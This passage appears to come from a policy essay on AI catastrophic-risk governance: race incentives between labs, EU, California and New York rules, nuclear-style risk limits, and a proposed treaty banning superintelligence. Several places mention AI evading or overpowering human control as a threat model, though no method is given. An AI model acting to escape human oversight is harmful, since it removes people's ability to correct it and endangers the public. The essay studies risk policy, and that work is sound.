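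The reward is probably large. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who points out that companies recoup much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but they also gain a great deal from staying ahead.

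Trust can solve the problem if there is no private reward for being first. If the reward is large enough, a company would rush even if it were certain that its rival would wait. The companies would then also need penalties for breaking an agreement, or the expectation that if one were caught cheating, everyone would rush next time. Both require the companies to be able to check on each other. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees is probably most useful as a way to do this. He calls it the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and Anthropic has adopted it without waiting for its rivals.

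### Who created the race

A company that uses the risk from its rivals as the baseline may have helped create that risk. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but says it also lets Anthropic pull other companies more strongly towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself.

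How much this matters depends on how strongly rivals respond. Suppose a company has a one-in-four chance of launching first, with a risk of 20% by its own estimate, and that the risk is 30% if a rival launches first. If the company stays in the race, the total risk is 27.5%. If it leaves, the risk is 30%, so staying seems to lower the risk by 2.5 points. But if its exit would ease the pressure on rivals and they took more care, their risk might fall to 27%, and leaving would be better. To justify staying, the company must therefore believe that its presence adds less than 2.5 points to its rivals' risk. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to stay has an obvious reason to assume it is small.

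Amodei can argue that Anthropic also lowers its rivals' risk. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this lowers rivals' risk by more than competition from Anthropic raises it, leaving would be a mistake. Anthropic can't undo a race that has already begun, so he can also argue that its past influence is irrelevant now, but each new model it releases still affects how fast others feel they must go next.

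The same dispute arises between countries. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for these systems. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race or worth running. If they are right, competition from an authoritarian rival is a weaker reason not to stop than Amodei thinks. Lifland takes the threat from China seriously but would first pause and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

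Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between AI companies are legally challenging and would need government support, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He also thinks governments should be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees. He expects many disputed decisions, but thinks giving governments this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own work.

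## Laws and a proposed treaty: limits, precaution and bans

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but none of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company chooses its own limit, and the laws hold it to that limit to different degrees. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban work towards superintelligence by treaty.

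### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced general-purpose models. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. It lists xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security.

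Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how a company should decide whether to go ahead:

1. The company identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It estimates the probability and severity of each risk. The estimate can be a number or just a word, such as "moderate" or "critical".
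3. It compares each risk with criteria that it has written itself, and adds a safety margin. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what models can do.
4. It proceeds only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

This is a fixed limit with an allowance for ambiguity. Suppose a company's limit is 1% and its best estimate of the risk is 0.5%. If its tests could be understating the risk by a factor of three, then with a sensible margin it would treat the risk as 1.5% and hold the model back. This resembles maxmin expected utility over a narrow range of estimates. Benefits play no part in the final comparison of risk with the limit, so a company can't excuse an unacceptable risk by pointing to the diseases its model might cure. But benefits can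 still influence the limit it chooses.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a company has to set its criteria in advance, which stops it from relaxing them when a launch is near. But two companies with identical models could agree that the risk is 0.5%, and one could launch because its limit is 1% while the other refuses because its limit is 0.1%. Both would have followed the code. Each company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, the EU's regulator, but Samwald and colleagues never define an acceptable risk, so the regulator has no common standard for judging them.

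The AI Office could develop a standard case by case if it has enough experts. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting asked the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is small compared with the $100 billion release in the previous section's example, so the power to keep a model off the market is a much greater deterrent.

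The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking the EU to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare.

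### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the New York version, which covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

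The definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability. A 1% chance of killing 60 people and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone could both qualify, although the second has about 14 million times as many expected deaths. A gradual loss of human control might not qualify, since the harm has to come from a single incident.

The New York and California laws both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as published by Public.Law, each company sets its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California.

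SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the RAISE Act's maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York opened registration for developers on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

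Earlier versions of both laws set a real limit on risk. The California bill that preceded SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 but then replaced it with the current text.

The remaining rule is that companies must keep their published promises. This gives a company a reason to promise little, since a strict promise is easier to break than a loose one. Still, publication lets customers and investors compare companies, and incident reports could narrow the range of plausible risks. But this information is useful only if somebody can act on it, and neither law lets the state block a release because it is too dangerous. New York's incident reports are also exempt from its public records law.

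### Numerical limits in other industries

Nuclear regulators do set numerical thresholds for risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, which is an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. Britain's safety regulator normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable, whatever the benefits, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep making the plant safer until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

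The British system combines a fixed limit with cost-benefit analysis. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, or roughly 1% a year. That is 100 times the British upper limit and 20,000 times the American goal.

Those limits protect individuals and don't depend on whether many people would die together. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. They allow an accident that kills ten people to happen once in 100,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 only once in a billion years, so an accident 100 times as deadly must be 10,000 times as rare. Extending this pattern to 8.3 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^23 a year. No argument about AI could be reliable enough to show that a system meets that limit.

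Numerical limits work for reactors because engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, then check their calculations against experience. At least five power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, a rate of about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This is worse than the American benchmark of one per 10,000. Regulators have tightened their requirements after accidents, but human extinction would leave nobody to correct the estimate.

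| Instrument | Who sets the limit | What the limit is | Can benefits justify exceeding it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Each company, in advance | Its own risk criteria, with a safety margin | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Each company | Whatever its published framework contains | Only if its framework allows this |
| British nuclear regulation | The regulator | A yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 | Not normally |
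| Proposed treaty | The governments that sign | No work towards superintelligence | No |

### The treaty as a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would forbid its members to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) or to allow activities that materially advance towards it. The ban includes those activities "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". Members would also have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent ASI development in countries that don't sign.

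This proposal doesn't depend on an unusually cautious decision rule. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods in *The Problem* (2024). At a 95% risk, even someone who maximises expected utility should refuse the common bet. It is harder to say whether someone who puts the risk at 10% or 20% should also support the treaty.

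*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents the proposal as a choice for heads of government about whether to sign. If they wrongly refuse to sign, the result is extinction. If they wrongly sign, they give up economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that stay out. This list omits the chance that enforcing the treaty leads to war. Barrett and colleagues describe both choices as potentially reversible, since countries could withdraw from the treaty or join it later. But they can join later only if nobody has built an uncontrollable system by then.

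The cutoff risk depends on what the ban achieves. A permanent ban that always holds gives the status quo, so in the common bet it beats proceeding only if the risk of extinction is above 90%. But suppose that a temporary ban allows enough safety research to cut the risk, p, to a quarter of its present level, and that the delay reduces the value of success from 10 to 9. The ban is then better if

9 × (1 − p ÷ 4) > 10 × (1 − p)

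which means p > 13%.

Suppose there is also some chance that a country breaks the ban and secretly builds superintelligence, with no delay and 1.5 times the original risk. The table shows the risk above which a ban is better than proceeding. The last column uses the earlier version of the bet that counts future generations, where the status quo is worth 91, success 100 and delayed success 99.

| Type of ban | Common bet | Counting future generations |
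|---|---|---|
| Permanent, always holds | 90% | 9% |
| Temporary, always holds | 13% | 1.3% |
| Temporary, 30% chance of being broken | 18% | 1.9% |
| Temporary, 60% chance of being broken | 70% | 67% |

If the chance of violation is 60%, the extra danger from violators cancels the whole benefit of the safety research. The ban is then better only at very high risks, where a violator's risk can't be one and a half times as large because it can't exceed 100%. So someone who puts the risk at 20% should support a temporary ban that is likely to hold and oppose one that isn't, whether or not they count future generations.

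Supporters can argue that few governments would cheat, because a government that believes superintelligence would kill everyone has no reason to build it. This makes the treaty easier to keep than one on nuclear weapons, which can benefit a country that has them. But the reasoning applies only to governments that share that belief. A government that thinks the risk is 2% would see a large advantage in being the only country still working on AI.

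### How much a government has to understand

Barrett and colleagues divide the argument for catastrophe into four claims, all of which must be true: current techniques can produce superintelligence, it won't share human goals, it will overpower human control, and the first such failure will be final. A person must be about 97% sure of each claim, given the ones before it, for the risk to exceed 90%, but only about 60% sure for it to exceed the 13% cutoff for a temporary ban. The case for the treaty also depends on two claims that Yudkowsky and Soares defend less fully: that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe, and that countries must sign it now.

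Barrett and colleagues want leaders to show that they understand such a decision before they make it. A leader would have to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it when the evidence changes. She would also list what she doesn't understand and say whether her decision depends on it. If it does, she should fill the gap, rely on someone with proven expertise or decline to decide.

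Superintelligence is close to the worst case for this method. Nobody has experience with such a system, so it is hard to say whose expertise a leader could rely on. There is also no mature theory of it, so people can check the quality of the reasoning but not the answer. Barrett and colleagues only sketched how to apply their method to the treaty and didn't test any decision-makers. They suspect that nobody could rebut every serious objection to the argument for catastrophe.

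AI companies will carry on while a government puts off its decision, so delay isn't neutral. Any requirement that a government understand superintelligence before banning it should also apply to allowing it. A leader doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk, only enough evidence to tell whether it is above her cutoff.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest deploying AI gradually, so that people learn more as they go. Like OpenAI's proposed limits, this helps only if people can survive early failures, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

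### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. Governments adopted a weak form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Anyone who maximises expected utility can accept this form, since a 10% risk of harm may be worth reducing.

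Stronger forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something that might be dangerous. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, took this approach. For AI, it would mean a company couldn't launch a system until it had shown the system was safe.

Samwald and colleagues endorse the precautionary principle for risks that scientific data can't yet fully assess. But they draw only a weak conclusion from it, that companies should take trends in AI development into account when they identify risks. The treaty is closer to the strong form of the principle, although its supporters would say they already have enough evidence of danger.

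The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Since neither launching advanced AI nor banning it is provably safe, a government can follow the principle only by ignoring some of the risks. Sunstein has defended a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes.

### Gardiner's conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version that avoids much of this problem. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the best worst case when people have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains above the minimum they can guarantee, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out fears with no evidence behind them.

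The estimates of AI risk in earlier sections run from 0.0001% by 2030 to 70% within three years, so the first condition seems to hold. But people may be able to rule out some of that range without a reliable probability. Someone confident that the risk is between 5% and 50% already knows enough to accept the common bet and to refuse the version that counts future generations only if the risk is above 9%. More careful methods might narrow the range further. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, credits the method of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with producing better-justified probabilities of survival. If she is right, the case for setting probabilities aside is weaker.

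Vredenburgh also notes that the method reverses the usual starting point. Its users assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then ask what might save us. This only partly resembles the burden of proof in strong precaution, because a person can start from that assumption and still conclude that survival is very likely.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. It holds for people who already live well and would only get richer. In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. But someone with a fatal disease who could live for centuries if AI succeeds doesn't meet the condition, because the status quo doesn't guarantee her any minimum worth protecting.

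Extinction clearly satisfies the third condition if we look only at the AI. But the condition is meant to separate a safe option from dangerous ones, and a world without advanced AI could also end in extinction. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic helps to separate the two, because a government could reasonably take pandemics and nuclear war seriously but think they are much less likely than AI to kill everyone. But it would then be comparing probabilities again, at least roughly.

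These conditions support a temporary ban better than a permanent one. Someone who cares a great deal about curing diseases may care much less whether the cures arrive in 10 years or 15, as long as she expects to be alive for them, but a permanent ban would mean giving them up.

### How much risk the public accepts

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that, for a similar benefit, people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as in skiing, than when others impose them. A small survey in Oregon in 1978 by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar pattern. People would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities, but held involuntary and unfamiliar risks to a stricter standard. The risk from AI is both involuntary and unfamiliar for most of the people it could kill.

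Recent polls also suggest that the public favours caution on AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. But "proven safe" could mean a risk of one in a million to one person and one in a hundred to another, so the result can't be used to set a numerical limit on risk.

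Asking people for the highest risk of extinction they would accept would help, but people find small probabilities hard to judge, and their answers would depend on the benefits the question described. A pollster would also have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose 45% of people would accept no risk, 35% would accept up to 1% and 20% would accept up to 10%. The average is 2.35%, the highest risk that a majority would accept is 1%, and the highest that everyone would accept is zero. A survey can't determine which of these figures to use, because that depends on whether people have a right to refuse a risk that most others want to take.

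A survey of Americans also leaves out about 96% of the people who would bear the risk. Even a perfect survey of the whole world would show only how much risk people accept, not how large the risk is. In nuclear regulation, a public body decides how much risk is tolerable, and the operator has to show that its reactor meets that standard. Under the EU code and the two state laws, an AI company decides both how much risk is acceptable and how large the risk is, though it bears only a small part of the harm if it gets either one wrong.
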